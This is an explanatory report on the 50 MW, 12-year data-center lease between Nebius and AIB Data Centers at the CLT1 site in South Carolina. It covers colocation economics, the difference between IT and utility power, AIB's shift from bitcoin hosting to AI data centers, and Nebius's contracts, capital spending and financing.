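# The 50-megawatt data-center agreement between Nebius and AIB Data Centers

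## What did Nebius and AIB Data Centers agree in September 2026?

On 30 September 2026, Nebius and AIB Data Centers (AIB) announced an agreement for 50 megawatts (MW) of data-center capacity. Nebius is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, and AIB is a small US developer that used to host bitcoin-mining machines. AIB is to build two data halls (rooms or buildings for powered and cooled racks of computers) at a site it calls CLT1 in Moore, Spartanburg County, South Carolina. It has not yet built either hall. Nebius is to rent both for an initial 12 years and install its own computing equipment in them.

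Two news agencies agree on the date, the parties and the capacity, but attribute the announcement to different companies. dpa-AFX, in *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026), credited Nebius and called the deal a "binding agreement" for 50 MW of IT capacity, the electrical power available to the computers. The Chinese financial newswire Cailianshe (财联社), in *AIB Data Centers与Nebius签署协议 将在美国东南部提供50MW AI数据中心容量* (2026), credited AIB and added details of the two halls, the 12-year initial term, and a separate 15-year agreement for 65 MW of electricity. AIB also told investors that it expected prepayments from its customer, and that debt and preferred equity would cover most of the construction cost.

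EconoTimes' *Nebius Deal Anchors AIB's AI Pivot Amid $4.8 Million Quarterly Loss* (2026), citing AIB's quarterly filing, reported that Nebius had since placed a security deposit and a fit-out charge in escrow, which is consistent with the agreement being binding. A fit-out charge is a tenant's payment towards preparing the space for its equipment, and escrow is an account from which a third party releases money on agreed conditions. AIB has also disclosed two five-year renewal options, according to EconoTimes' *AIB Data Centers Shows $6.56 Billion in Illustrative Contract Value* (2026), so the tenancy could last 22 years.

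### How a neocloud earns money

Nebius is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company that sells little except time on AI chips. The big general cloud platforms, or hyperscalers, sell storage, databases and business software as well as computing. A neocloud buys graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, and connects them into large clusters. It sells access to small customers by the hour and to large ones under multi-year contracts.

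A neocloud's income therefore depends on how many chips it has running, how much of the time customers rent them, and at what price. Most of its costs are fixed, because it has already bought its chips, often with borrowed money, and it owes rent on the hall whether or not anyone rents the chips. A GPU stored in a warehouse until a building is finished loses value every month and earns nothing, so a neocloud tries to have powered space ready when its chips arrive.

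Nebius is almost entirely an AI infrastructure business. Analysts' estimates published by S&P Global (2026) in June put its 2026 revenue at $3.4 billion, including $3.3 billion from AI infrastructure. S&P Global also counted more than $45 billion in long-term AI cloud agreements, including a five-year deal with Meta worth up to $27 billion. Second-quarter sales were $582.3 million, according to Euronext's *Nebius powers past estimates*. Four quarters at that rate would total about $2.3 billion, so the full-year estimate assumes that Nebius will keep bringing new chips into service quickly, all of which need data-center space with power.

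### Who owns what in a colocation deal

Nebius will get its space at CLT1 through colocation, in which a landlord supplies space, power and cooling and the tenant brings its own computers. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, contrasts colocation companies, which lease space to others, with hyperscalers, which run vast facilities mainly for their own workloads. Neoclouds are a growing class of colocation tenants that rent out processing power to startups, research labs and businesses.

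Cleary Gottlieb calls what the landlord supplies a "powered shell", a structure with electricity in which tenants put their own servers. AIB plans to provide more than that term suggests. AIB Data Centers' *Investor Presentation* (August 2026) described CLT1 as a "turn-key" colocation campus, with liquid cooling for racks that draw 150 kilowatts or more each. At that density, a 25 MW hall holds fewer than 170 racks, and each rack gives off as much heat as a hundred domestic heaters. The design also includes N+1 redundancy, meaning one more unit of each critical kind of equipment than the load requires, so that a single failure does not stop the computers.

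At CLT1, AIB will own the building, the electrical equipment and the cooling plant, and Nebius will own the racks and chips. Nebius's customers pay Nebius for computing, and Nebius pays AIB for capacity. AIB pays the electricity company, but under its standard lease terms the tenant reimburses the cost of the energy.

This division also splits the risk. AIB's customers pay for the IT capacity they have contracted, regardless of how much they use their machines. If the rental price of GPUs falls by half, Nebius bears the loss, and AIB is affected only if Nebius can no longer pay. AIB advertises the model as having "no hardware risk", but it still risks building late or over budget, or losing a tenant after building an expensive hall.

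### Why the deal is in megawatts

Megawatts are a more useful measure of the halls for a tenant than floor area or number of chips. AI racks use so much electricity in so little space that a hall usually runs out of power or cooling long before it runs out of floor. A chip count could also go out of date, since Nebius may replace its hardware more than once in 12 years. AIB can promise to deliver a certain number of megawatts and remove the resulting heat, but not how much computing Nebius will get from that power.

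Power can be roughly converted into computing capacity for any one generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) estimates that 50 MW of IT power at a working site in Vineland, New Jersey, supports computing equal to about 57,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick. Nebius owns the chips at the site, and Microsoft is the likely user. Epoch AI believes the chips are Nvidia's B300, a later and faster model, so there would be fewer than 57,000 of them.

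Two different quantities go by the name of megawatts, however, and data-center companies do not always make clear which one they mean. IT capacity, which AIB also calls critical IT load, is the power that reaches the computers. Utility power is everything the site may draw from the electricity company. It has to be larger, because the site must also run pumps, fans and chillers, and because transformers and backup systems lose some energy as heat. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

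PUE = total power drawn by the site ÷ power used by the computers

AIB designed CLT1 for a PUE of 1.3. Multiplying 50 MW of IT capacity by 1.3 gives 65 MW, the size of the electricity agreement. At full load, the other 15 MW would go to cooling, losses and the rest of the building.

AIB Data Centers used both measures in its August presentation. It listed a CLT1 lease under negotiation as 50 MW on one page and the planned lease of the full site as 65 MW on another, with a note that the chart showed utility load. The contracted power AIB claims across its two main sites, about 120 MW, is also utility power, so the capacity it could rent out would be smaller.

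S&P Global reported that Nebius was targeting more than 4 gigawatts of contracted power by the end of 2026. CLT1 would be less than 2 percent of that on either measure. AIB had no customer for any of the four other sites it was promoting in mid-October.

### The stages of a data-center project

The table lists the steps from first talks to a working data hall, any of which can stall a project, and shows where CLT1 stood in early December 2026. The status of the contract, financing and construction comes from EconoTimes's report on AIB's third-quarter results of 16 November. The electricity dates come from BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure's *Form 8-K* (2026), which AIB filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June under its former name.

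| Stage | What happens | CLT1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The parties outline a deal, usually without binding themselves to it | Past |
| Binding contract | The landlord takes on a duty to deliver capacity, the tenant a duty to pay | Signed; announced 30 September 2026 |
| Financing | Lenders and investors commit the construction money | Tenant's money in escrow and AIB's first draw received; project financing outstanding |
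| Construction | The developer obtains permits, orders equipment and builds | Board approved redevelopment on 11 November; permits and building work outstanding |
| Power | The utility delivers electricity under its agreement with the site | Agreement signed 27 May; first delivery targeted for 15 December |
| Acceptance | The tenant confirms that a hall works as promised and takes it over | Not reached; AIB targets late 2027 for the first hall |

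Company announcements can obscure the difference between the first two rows. A letter of intent states that two parties intend to make a deal, but it usually doesn't bind them to the main terms. In practice, it lets a developer begin design work and show investors that somebody is interested. In the press release attached to its June filing, BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure described letters of intent with "a leading AI company and a financial institution" as 25 MW of "committed" IT load, a strong word for such documents. Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) put the potential value of the two letters at more than $500 million. AIB named neither party, so there is no good reason to treat the letters as an early version of the Nebius deal.

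The lease that AIB was negotiating in August is a better match for the Nebius contract. Both cover 50 MW of IT capacity and include two five-year renewal options, but the lease under negotiation had an initial term of ten years. AIB did not name that prospective tenant either, and it warned that the talks might not lead to a signed lease. If the tenant was Nebius, the two sides added two years to the initial term in the last weeks of negotiations.

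Nebius has also signed a preliminary framework with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and the developer DataVolt, under which it would take "up to" 50 MW at a planned campus on the Red Sea, as Telecompaper reported in *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The CLT1 contract is binding and sets a fixed capacity, but Nebius may terminate it and recover what it has prepaid if AIB's delays meet certain conditions.

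Financing normally follows the contract because lenders lend against it. AIB intends to use project debt, which is borrowed by the company that owns a single project and repaid mainly from that project's income. Until a tenant signs, there is no such income to show lenders. AIB also plans to raise preferred equity, an ownership stake whose holders are paid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders. In its October presentation, AIB cautioned that it could not be sure of getting the financing on the terms it expected, EconoTimes reported. In November it still listed financing among the conditions for delivering the halls on time.

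Power appears late in the table because electricity has to flow before anyone can test a hall, but the contract for it can be signed much earlier. AIB tells investors that its policy is to secure signed utility agreements before it breaks ground. At CLT1 it concluded its electric service agreement, the contract under which a utility supplies a site up to a stated maximum, four months before the announcement with Nebius. AIB could therefore offer a tenant contracted power, which is scarce. The agreement also commits AIB to a minimum charge of $400,000 a month from 1 October 2026, more than a year before the first hall is due, although it may defer half of the charge at first.

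The owner of a colocation project starts collecting regular rent after acceptance, when the tenant takes possession of the hall. Engineers typically test a new hall first, using banks of heaters to imitate computers. They check that power and cooling hold up at the contracted level and that the backup equipment takes over when something fails. In August, before it had a signed lease, AIB Data Centers expected revenue from the rebuilt CLT1 to start in the second half of 2027.

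## Who is AIB Data Centers?

AIB Data Centers Inc. is a holding company with its head office in New York. Until 2026 its business was housing other companies' bitcoin-mining machines at a single 40 MW site in Moore. It had never built or run a data hall for AI computing when Nebius signed the agreement. AIB Data Centers' *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026), filed on 13 August, describes most of the company's history.

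AIB operates through a subsidiary, One Blockchain LLC. In Moore, One Blockchain ran a form of colocation for bitcoin miners, who owned their machines and paid mainly for electricity. VCV Digital Solutions took control of One Blockchain in February 2024. The VCV group and its associates still do business with AIB.

### How a bitcoin host reached the stock market

A private company usually goes public through an initial public offering, in which it raises money by selling new shares to investors. It can also merge with a company that is already listed. The listed company is often small and short of cash, while the private company's owners contribute the main business and take most of the shares in the combined company.

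One Blockchain merged with Signing Day Sports, a small company with an app for high-school athletes who want college teams to recruit them. Signing Day Sports' shares traded on NYSE American, the New York Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. The two companies agreed to merge on 27 May 2025, amended the agreement twice and completed the merger on 16 March 2026. Both became subsidiaries of a new parent company, BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure, and their owners exchanged their holdings for shares in the parent. Those shares began trading on NYSE American on 17 March under the ticker AIB.

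One Blockchain's owners received 33.2 million shares, about 88 percent of the total. Signing Day Sports' shareholders received 3.2 million, or 8.5 percent, and One Blockchain's financial adviser, Maxim Group, received the remaining 3 percent or so as its fee. Accountants call this a reverse merger because they treat the private business as the buyer, even though the public company had the listing. AIB's accounts therefore continue those of One Blockchain, and its figures for 2024 and 2025 cover bitcoin hosting.

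AIB Data Centers recorded a purchase price of $18.9 million for Signing Day Sports, whose liabilities exceeded its identifiable assets by about $100,000. It therefore recorded about $19 million of goodwill, the amount by which the price exceeded the company's identifiable assets minus its liabilities. AIB describes the sports business as incidental to its operations, so One Blockchain's owners probably wanted the merger mainly for the stock-exchange listing. The merger brought them little money, since Signing Day Sports had about $253,000 in cash and paid $1.33 million towards the costs of the deal. AIB raised its first substantial capital three months later, in a separate share sale.

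Under the merger terms, One Blockchain's former owners would also receive up to 3.9 million extra shares if earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) reached $25 million in 2026. That target was more than the company's revenue in either of the two previous years, and AIB considered the chance of reaching it remote when the merger closed.

AIB also acquired litigation involving Signing Day Sports, which investors have named among many defendants in three proposed class actions in New York. The suits allege manipulation of the shares of very small companies. AIB says the complaints contain no specific allegations of wrongdoing by Signing Day Sports.

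The parent company changed its name to AIB Data Centers on 25 June 2026, as it reported in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 29 June, but kept its ticker. On 23 June it had set up another subsidiary, AIB CLT1 LLC, to hold the property, contracts and borrowing for the Moore project.

### Why hosting stopped paying

AIB's revenue and profits were falling well before it shut the site down. The annual figures below come from Quartr, the first-half 2026 figures from AIB's quarterly report, and the third-quarter figures from EconoTimes.

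| Period | Revenue | Gross profit or loss | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $22.9 million | $8.2 million | $5.7 million |
| 2025 | $18.5 million | $3.5 million | −$0.8 million |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.9 million | $0.6 million | −$0.3 million |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2.9 million | −$0.5 million | −$3.5 million |
| Third quarter 2026 | $0.8 million | −$0.9 million | −$4.8 million |

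In the first nine months of 2026, AIB lost about $8.6 million, roughly as much as it took in. The first-quarter loss would have been larger without the $1.33 million from Signing Day Sports, which AIB credited against its expenses. Hosting accounted for only part of the losses, as the costs of being a listed company and preparing the AI business also grew. In the second quarter, selling, general and administrative expenses were $2.7 million, triple those of a year earlier. AIB started the year with $15,265 in cash, and Quartr noted that one of AIB's registration filings disclosed a going-concern risk, meaning doubt about whether the company could keep operating.

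A hosting company's margin depends on the gap between what it charges and what it pays for a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. In the second quarter of 2025, AIB charged its customers an average of 6.9 cents and paid 4.9 cents. A year later it charged 6.3 cents and paid 6.6 cents, losing 0.3 cents per kWh before other costs.

The price AIB charged fell because its contracts gave customers concessions when bitcoin's price was low. Its electricity costs rose partly because its utility charges estimated prices during the year and corrects them later with a bill called a true-up. In the second quarter of 2026, AIB received a true-up of $933,620 for 2025. AIB blamed a jump in the cost of transporting natural gas and a long drought, which reduced hydroelectric output and forced Duke, the power company, to buy more gas. AIB could not pass the extra cost on to its customers.

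If the whole true-up fell on that quarter, it added about 2 cents to AIB's cost for each kWh it billed. The electricity AIB used that quarter may therefore still have cost less than its customers paid for it, and the quarter's results probably make hosting look worse than it was.

Bitcoin's fall was harder to wait out because miners earn bitcoin but pay for power in dollars. The price had dropped from more than $93,000 at the start of the year to about $62,000 on 5 June. AIB switched off the site that day, saying its hosting was uneconomic at what its customers were earning. It turned the power back on for about two weeks in September, EconoTimes reported, before its board approved a permanent wind-down in November.

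AI colocation offered higher and steadier income. At its 2024 peak in the table, the site brought in about $570,000 per megawatt of utility power, and AIB had to pay for electricity out of that. According to industry data cited by AIB Data Centers, recent rents for large AI deployments were $1.7 million to $1.9 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity. Under the leases AIB was seeking, the tenant would also pay for energy. But the new buildings would cost far more than bitcoin containers, so the higher rent alone does not make the conversion profitable.

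### What became of the first letters of intent

AIB had prospective AI customers before it announced the Nebius agreement. The letters of intent for 25 MW that it publicised in the spring appear to correspond to two proposals in the registration statement for its June share sale. In the larger one, which had reached the draft-lease stage, a "global cloud provider" would have leased 20 MW of IT capacity, or about 26 MW of utility power. The other was a non-binding letter of intent for about 5 MW more. AIB had expected its first revenue from the two proposals in early 2027 if both went ahead.

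By 13 August AIB was negotiating with a single prospective tenant for the whole site. AIB called this an expansion in scope from the earlier proposals, but did not say whether the cloud provider had asked for more space or a different company had replaced it. Nebius has since contracted for all 50 MW of IT capacity planned at CLT1, which leaves no room there for a separate 5 MW customer.

The change replaced two smaller AIB contracts with one large one and delayed the company's first expected AI revenue to late 2027. It also kept AIB dependent on very few customers. Blue Ridge Digital Mining accounted for 92 percent of AIB's revenue in the first half of 2025, although Blue Ridge itself served several miners. In the first half of 2026, two customers accounted for nearly all of AIB's revenue.

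### A pipeline that keeps changing

AIB also advertises sites that it hopes to develop after CLT1. Its totals for this "pipeline" have risen and fallen during 2026 and may not all count the same things, since companies use the word for anything from a project under contract to a plot of land they have looked at.

| When AIB gave the figure | Total | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Results for 2025 | 715 MW | A multi-site development pipeline, with $9.9 billion of spending planned for 2026–2030 |
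| Investor conference, June 2026 | 485 MW | A pipeline for its move into AI data centers |
| August 2026 | 570 MW | CLT1 and other sites at various stages, including early evaluation |
| Investor update, October 2026 | 345 MW | 120 MW with contracted power, 60 MW under letters of intent and 165 MW under earlier exclusivity arrangements |

The 345 MW is the sum of three figures in Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) investor relations material* (2026). Subtracting the 65 MW at CLT1 leaves 280 MW, which matches the "280 MW expansion pipeline" that AIB presented at another conference after signing the Nebius agreement, according to Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). On the same basis, the August total was 505 MW. AIB was therefore promoting much less capacity beyond CLT1 in October than in August, though more of it had contracted power.

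The August total was the least solid of those that AIB broke down by site. Only CLT1's 65 MW had a signed electricity agreement, and AIB had no definitive lease, purchase or development agreement for any of the other sites. The largest site, the 200 MW DEN-01, was still in early evaluation and exceeded the limit of 150 MW per project in the strategy AIB described in the same presentation. By October AIB was aiming for facilities of 40 to 90 MW.

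In September, AIB bought a 29.4-acre site in Texas for $17.2 million, which took its contracted power to 120 MW, according to The Datatech Times' *AIB Data Centers acquires Texas site to reach 120 MW contracted power* (2026). The purchase added about 55 MW. This is probably the Dallas-area site on AIB's August list, which had a first phase of 15 MW and a possible expansion of 40 MW.

AIB has published large financial estimates for these plans. In August it estimated annual EBITDA of about $872 million by multiplying an assumed $1.5 million per megawatt by the full 570 MW. Its adjusted EBITDA for the latest quarter was a loss of $3.1 million. In October it presented $6.56 billion of "illustrative" contract value over 12 years for four sites other than CLT1, assuming rents would rise 3 percent a year. EconoTimes reported that three of the four sites had no signed utility agreement, and AIB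 said the figure was neither a revenue forecast nor a target.

### Managers and related companies

Jerry Tang, AIB's founder and chief executive, has a background in banking and infrastructure development. Jolienne Halisky, the chief financial officer, previously held senior finance jobs at Deloitte, Siemens Energy and Weatherford. Christopher Iannacone, who leads construction, worked on data centers for Amazon, and Gary Heitz, the head of sales, came from Google and Dell. AIB tells investors that its team has delivered more than 3 gigawatts of data centers, a figure based on their work for earlier employers.

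At the end of June, Tang and Halisky concluded that AIB's disclosure controls were not effective. The company had too few accounting staff to divide tasks so that people checked each other's work, and it lacked sufficient written policies for accounting and IT. It has since hired finance staff, adopted purchasing rules and installed software to track construction costs, but it has not yet used the new controls long enough to declare the problem solved. Such weaknesses are common in small, newly listed companies, but they are a greater concern at AIB because it is about to place very large orders for equipment and building work.

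AIB also does a good deal of business with companies connected to its owners. Two entities controlled nearly 70 percent of its shares before the June share sale, according to Quartr. The sale roughly doubled the number of shares, and in August Tiger Cloud LLC owned about 19.9 percent. Tiger Cloud handles some administration and payroll for AIB, which reimbursed it $865,000 in the first half of 2026, up from $159,000 a year earlier. At the end of June, Tiger Cloud owed AIB $1.7 million.

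AIB has also lent VCV Digital Infrastructure Holdings $1.08 million without interest. The money supports VCV's guarantees to the Moore site's electricity supplier, so AIB benefits from the loan too. Blue Ridge, AIB's main customer in 2025, is a VCV subsidiary and held the hosting contract with Bitmain, a manufacturer of mining machines. In May 2025, 12 days before the merger agreement, AIB's operating company agreed to buy 60 containers for mining equipment from Blue Ridge for $2.3 million, payable in instalments until July 2027. It still owed more than half of the price when it switched off the Moore site just over a year later.

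The planned Minnesota campus would be a larger transaction of this kind. Tiger Cloud owns the company that holds the land, and AIB has paid that company a refundable $1.2 million deposit under a non-binding letter of intent. AIB tells investors that it commits capital only after a site has a power agreement, control of the land and a grid connection, but the Minnesota site still had no signed utility agreement in October. A refundable deposit is a small exception to that policy. However, the seller is also one of AIB's largest shareholders, so the price and terms of any final purchase are worth checking. AIB says it reviews all related-party transactions for appropriateness.

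### Eyal Rozen and Nebius

Eyal Rozen, AIB's former chief operating officer, previously worked in business development at Nebius. In May 2026 he was leading AIB's business development team, which was talking to several prospective customers, according to the press release in BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026). He and Tang signed the electricity agreement for CLT1.

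Rozen gave notice on 11 August and left on 14 August, nearly seven weeks before the companies announced the Nebius contract. According to AIB Data Centers' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 21 August, his separation terms included three months' salary, health insurance payments until the end of the year at the latest, and a ban on competing with AIB or soliciting its contacts during those three months. AIB gave no reason for his resignation and did not mention Nebius in that filing. Its quarterly report of 13 August disclosed his departure and the talks with a single tenant for CLT1, but did not name the tenant or describe any role for Rozen in the negotiations.

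## Why does Nebius rent capacity from other companies?

Nebius rents data-center space because its customers want more computing than its own buildings can hold. Landlords supply the money and builders for the rented halls, so Nebius can add space while it works on its own campuses. The largest of those campuses could be more than 20 times the size of CLT1.

### From Yandex to Nvidia chips

Nebius came out of Yandex, the Russian internet-search company. Arkady Volozh, who founded both, left Russia after its war on Ukraine began. He said in March 2026 that he had sold Yandex's assets for about $2.5 billion and used the proceeds to launch Nebius, according to New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts*. The two businesses separated in 2024, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). Morningstar's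 *Nebius Group NV* describes the company as a carve-out that followed the sanctions on Russia. Nebius is now based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq.

Nebius mainly uses Nvidia GPUs, in servers it designs itself, and supplies its own cloud software with them. It also owns a self-driving business, Avride, and a programming school, TripleTen, but they contribute very little income. The AI cloud brought in $974 million of the $981 million in revenue Nebius reported for the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026).

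### What Nebius has promised its customers

Nebius signed its largest firm contract with Microsoft on 8 September 2025. Nebius will supply Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity at Vineland, New Jersey, for five years, delivered in batches during 2025 and 2026, according to its *Form 6-K* (2025). The contract is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, or about $19.4 billion if Microsoft buys more services or capacity.

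If Nebius delivers a batch of capacity late, it owes Microsoft damages. If the batch is still missing after a grace period, Microsoft may cancel it unless Nebius can provide alternative capacity. That exception gives Nebius a reason to hold space in several places, although the space helps only if Nebius has not already sold it.

Meta has signed two contracts with Nebius. Nebius reported the first, worth $3 billion over five years, in its results in November 2025 (Converge Digest, *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract*, 2025). The second, from March 2026, commits Meta to $12 billion and could reach $27 billion. Nebius expects capacity for the second contract to start coming online in early 2027.

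The firm parts of the Microsoft and Meta contracts total about $32 billion. In August, Nebius's *Letter to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026) put all customer commitments at more than $40 billion, so two companies account for most of them. In March, those large customers were using roughly half of Nebius's computing capacity, and AI developers and businesses on its cloud platform were using the rest. Nebius has since added other sizeable customers, including the AI developers Reflection and Cohere in the second quarter. Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake later signed their first multi-year agreements.

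Volozh said in November 2025 that Nebius had sold all its available capacity. In August 2026 he told shareholders that the company could sell all its planned 2027 capacity at current prices, but was holding some back for customers with immediate needs.

Nebius expresses its prices as annual revenue per megawatt. It gave the 2026 base as $12 million, while deals signed in the second quarter averaged more than $20 million. Third-quarter deals exceeded $25 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). Nebius has also begun selling blocks of capacity for three to six months, for which it sees a chance to charge an annualized $40 million to $50 million per megawatt.

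Rent is small by comparison, since the market rents AIB cites are less than a tenth of $20 million per megawatt. At that price, a full 25 MW hall would bring Nebius about $42 million a month, nearly as much as a year's rent on the hall. Nebius must pay for chips and electricity out of that revenue, and prices may change by late 2027. Even so, it would gain much more by getting a hall a few months earlier than by negotiating a lower rent.

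### How Nebius pays for its growth

Nebius's revenue has grown quickly in 2026, but its capital spending has grown by far larger amounts. The table combines Nebius's figures for the first two quarters with those ServerNews reported for the third. First-quarter capital spending is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
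| First quarter | $399 million | $130 million | about $2.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $582 million | $236 million | about $5.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $981 million | $466 million | $7.3 billion |

Nebius made a $50.4 million operating profit in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). It still had a net loss of $37.5 million, mainly because it paid $112.5 million in interest and spent $49.5 million persuading holders of convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. Nebius reported a net profit of $393 million for the first nine months, but this included a $781 million gain from revaluing its stakes in other companies.

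An accounting change has also helped Nebius's reported results. Since the start of 2026 the company has spread the cost of its servers over five years instead of four, which cuts the annual charge for a new server by a fifth. Its forecast that it will break even before tax by the end of 2027 relies on this five-year period. If chips lose their value faster than that, the reported profits will have been too high.

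At the end of September, Nebius had $7.4 billion in cash and $14 billion in long-term debt. Its cash was about equal to its capital spending over the previous three months. It now expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026, above its earlier range of $20 billion to $25 billion. That implies more than $11 billion in the fourth quarter. For 2027, it forecasts $40 billion to $45 billion of capital spending and $12 billion to $13 billion of revenue.

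Customers provide a growing part of the money by paying in advance. Nebius expects about $10 billion in prepayments in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027. On second-quarter deals, prepayments covered 50 to 60 percent of the related capital spending. On third-quarter deals that met certain criteria, they exceeded it. Nebius owes customers computing in return, and it can't count the prepayments as revenue until it delivers that computing.

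Nebius also borrows against its contracts. In July it raised $775 million in its first loan of this kind, secured on installed GPUs and the income from one customer with a strong credit rating. The interest rate was 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US rate. Volozh expects prepayments and similar loans to cover 75 to 85 percent of the 2027 capital spending, 金融界 reported. Nebius would have to find the remaining $6 billion to $11 billion from its own cash, other debt or new shares. In ServerNews's less favourable account, the 75 to 85 percent includes Nebius's own cash.

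Selling shares has become less attractive to Nebius. By the end of June it had raised about $2.8 billion by selling them at an average price of almost $224. The shares fell sharply the week before the third-quarter results, then fell about another 10 percent before the market opened on the day of the results.

AIB's lenders will depend on Nebius for CLT1's income, so Nebius's finances matter to them too. At the market rents AIB cites, CLT1 would cost Nebius less than 1 percent of the revenue it forecasts for 2027. Nebius could easily afford that if its growth continued. The danger for AIB is that Nebius stops getting prepayments and credit while it is still committed to spending several times its revenue.

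### Three routes to capacity

In its August letter, Nebius described three ways to add capacity. It can own a data center, rent space through colocation, or use what it calls an asset-light partnership, a model it introduced in the summer of 2026. In these partnerships, another company pays for the building and chips, and Nebius supplies the design, cloud software and customers.

| | Owned site | Colocation | Asset-light partnership |
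|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | Nebius | Landlord | Partner |
| Chips and servers | Nebius | Nebius | Partner, following Nebius's design |
| Cloud software and sales | Nebius | Nebius | Nebius |
| Capital Nebius needs | Most | Mainly for chips | Very little |
| What Nebius controls | The whole project | The computers, but not the construction | The design and software |
| Speed | Slowest from an empty site | Depends on how far the landlord has got | Depends on the partner's site |

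Nebius's biggest projects are on land it controls. In March 2026 it announced a campus in Independence, Missouri, with up to 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, and a few weeks later an agreement to build a 310-megawatt site in Finland, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026). In May Nebius (2026) announced it had secured land and up to 1.2 gigawatts of power for another site of its own, in Pennsylvania. By August it was building at some of its US sites.

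Owning a campus lets Nebius decide the order of work, choose the cooling and expand when a new generation of chips arrives. Nebius also avoids paying a landlord's profit. A small developer such as AIB probably pays more to borrow than Nebius, and has to recover that cost through the rent. But owning means Nebius has to pay for land, substations and buildings long before a customer can use them, and it needs enough staff to manage several huge projects at once.

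Leasing spares Nebius the cost of constructing a data center, but it still has to buy the equipment inside, which costs much more. Nebius (2026) said in June that it was investing about £1.7 billion in three new UK deployments with a combined 65 MW, or about £26 million per megawatt. At the same rate, its own investment at CLT1 would be around £1.3 billion. Nebius therefore still takes most of the financial risk at a leased site, while the landlord controls when Nebius can start earning money from its chips.

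The asset-light model would reduce that investment further. Nebius expects high profit margins from the model because it would spend little of its own money. But the partner would own the chips and would presumably want a large share of the income in return. Nebius would also depend on the partner to raise money for both the building and the hardware. AIB is still trying to finance two halls, so it could hardly have financed the chips too.

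Leasing is fastest when the landlord has a finished hall. AIB has not built its halls yet, but its signed electricity agreement gives it a head start over a landlord still waiting for power.

### How the AIB lease compares with the others

Nebius's largest known landlord in the 2026 deals is Mega Or, an Israeli property company. At the end of November, Nebius announced a third agreement with Mega Or, for 134 MW of IT capacity at two sites, according to 中财网's *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026). The two earlier agreements covered a total of 88 MW. The table compares the new Mega Or contract with the AIB lease and the preliminary Saudi framework.

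| Landlord or developer | Size | Initial term | Due | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIB, South Carolina | 50 MW | 12 years, with two five-year options | First hall in late 2027 | Yes |
| Mega Or, two sites | 134 MW | 7 years, with a five-year option | Second quarter of 2028 | Yes, a signed contract |
| Humain and DataVolt, Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 MW | Not fixed by a lease | Not fixed by a lease | No, a preliminary framework |

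Nebius is also taking space from Greenergy in Estonia and Vantage in Wales. It listed Estonia and the UK among the places where it added contracted capacity in the second quarter, but gave no separate figure for either landlord. The 65 MW it announced for the UK is a total across three sites that it expects to reach in 2027.

AIB's lease is smaller than the new Mega Or contract and lasts five years longer. AIB may have needed the longer term to borrow against the rent, because lenders want income that lasts at least as long as their loans. Nebius has signed with Mega Or three times, which suggests that it prefers to return to a landlord it knows when it can.

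ServerNews reported that Nebius had about 4 gigawatts of contracted power in November and was aiming for 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. The 50 MW at CLT1 equals 1.25 percent of the 4 gigawatts. Nebius defines contracted power by its commitments for land and electricity, so it may be fairer to count the site's 65 MW of utility power, or about 1.6 percent. If Nebius reaches its target, these shares will fall to 1 percent and 1.3 percent.

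Much less of that power is connected, meaning ready for use at data centers. In November 2025 Nebius set a target of 800 MW to 1 gigawatt of connected power by the end of 2026. The 50 MW would be 5 to 6 percent of that target, and 65 MW would be 6.5 to 8 percent. These percentages overstate CLT1's future importance, because Nebius plans to add more than 1 gigawatt a year from 2027 and the first South Carolina hall will not open until near the end of that year.

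The gap between Nebius's contracted and connected power helps explain why it keeps signing leases. Nebius raised its contracted-power target for the end of 2026 from 1 gigawatt in August 2025 to 5 gigawatts a year later. Most of that capacity cannot generate revenue yet, and a big campus may take several years to use its full power allocation. Leasing even a fairly small hall is useful if it opens while the large sites are unfinished.

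### What late halls cost Nebius in 2026

In August, Nebius forecast 2026 revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. By November, it expected revenue at the low end of that range, according to 金融界 and ServerNews. 中财网 described this as a cut to $3.1 billion and attributed it to late deployments. That figure is near the low end, so Nebius appears to have narrowed its forecast without going below the original minimum.

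Nebius had $1.96 billion in revenue in the first nine months, as Telecompaper reported in *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). A full-year total of $3.0 billion to $3.1 billion leaves about $1.04 billion to $1.14 billion for the fourth quarter. Revenue would then grow 6 to 16 percent from the third quarter, after growing 68 percent from the second quarter to the third. Nebius had signed more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of the third quarter, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

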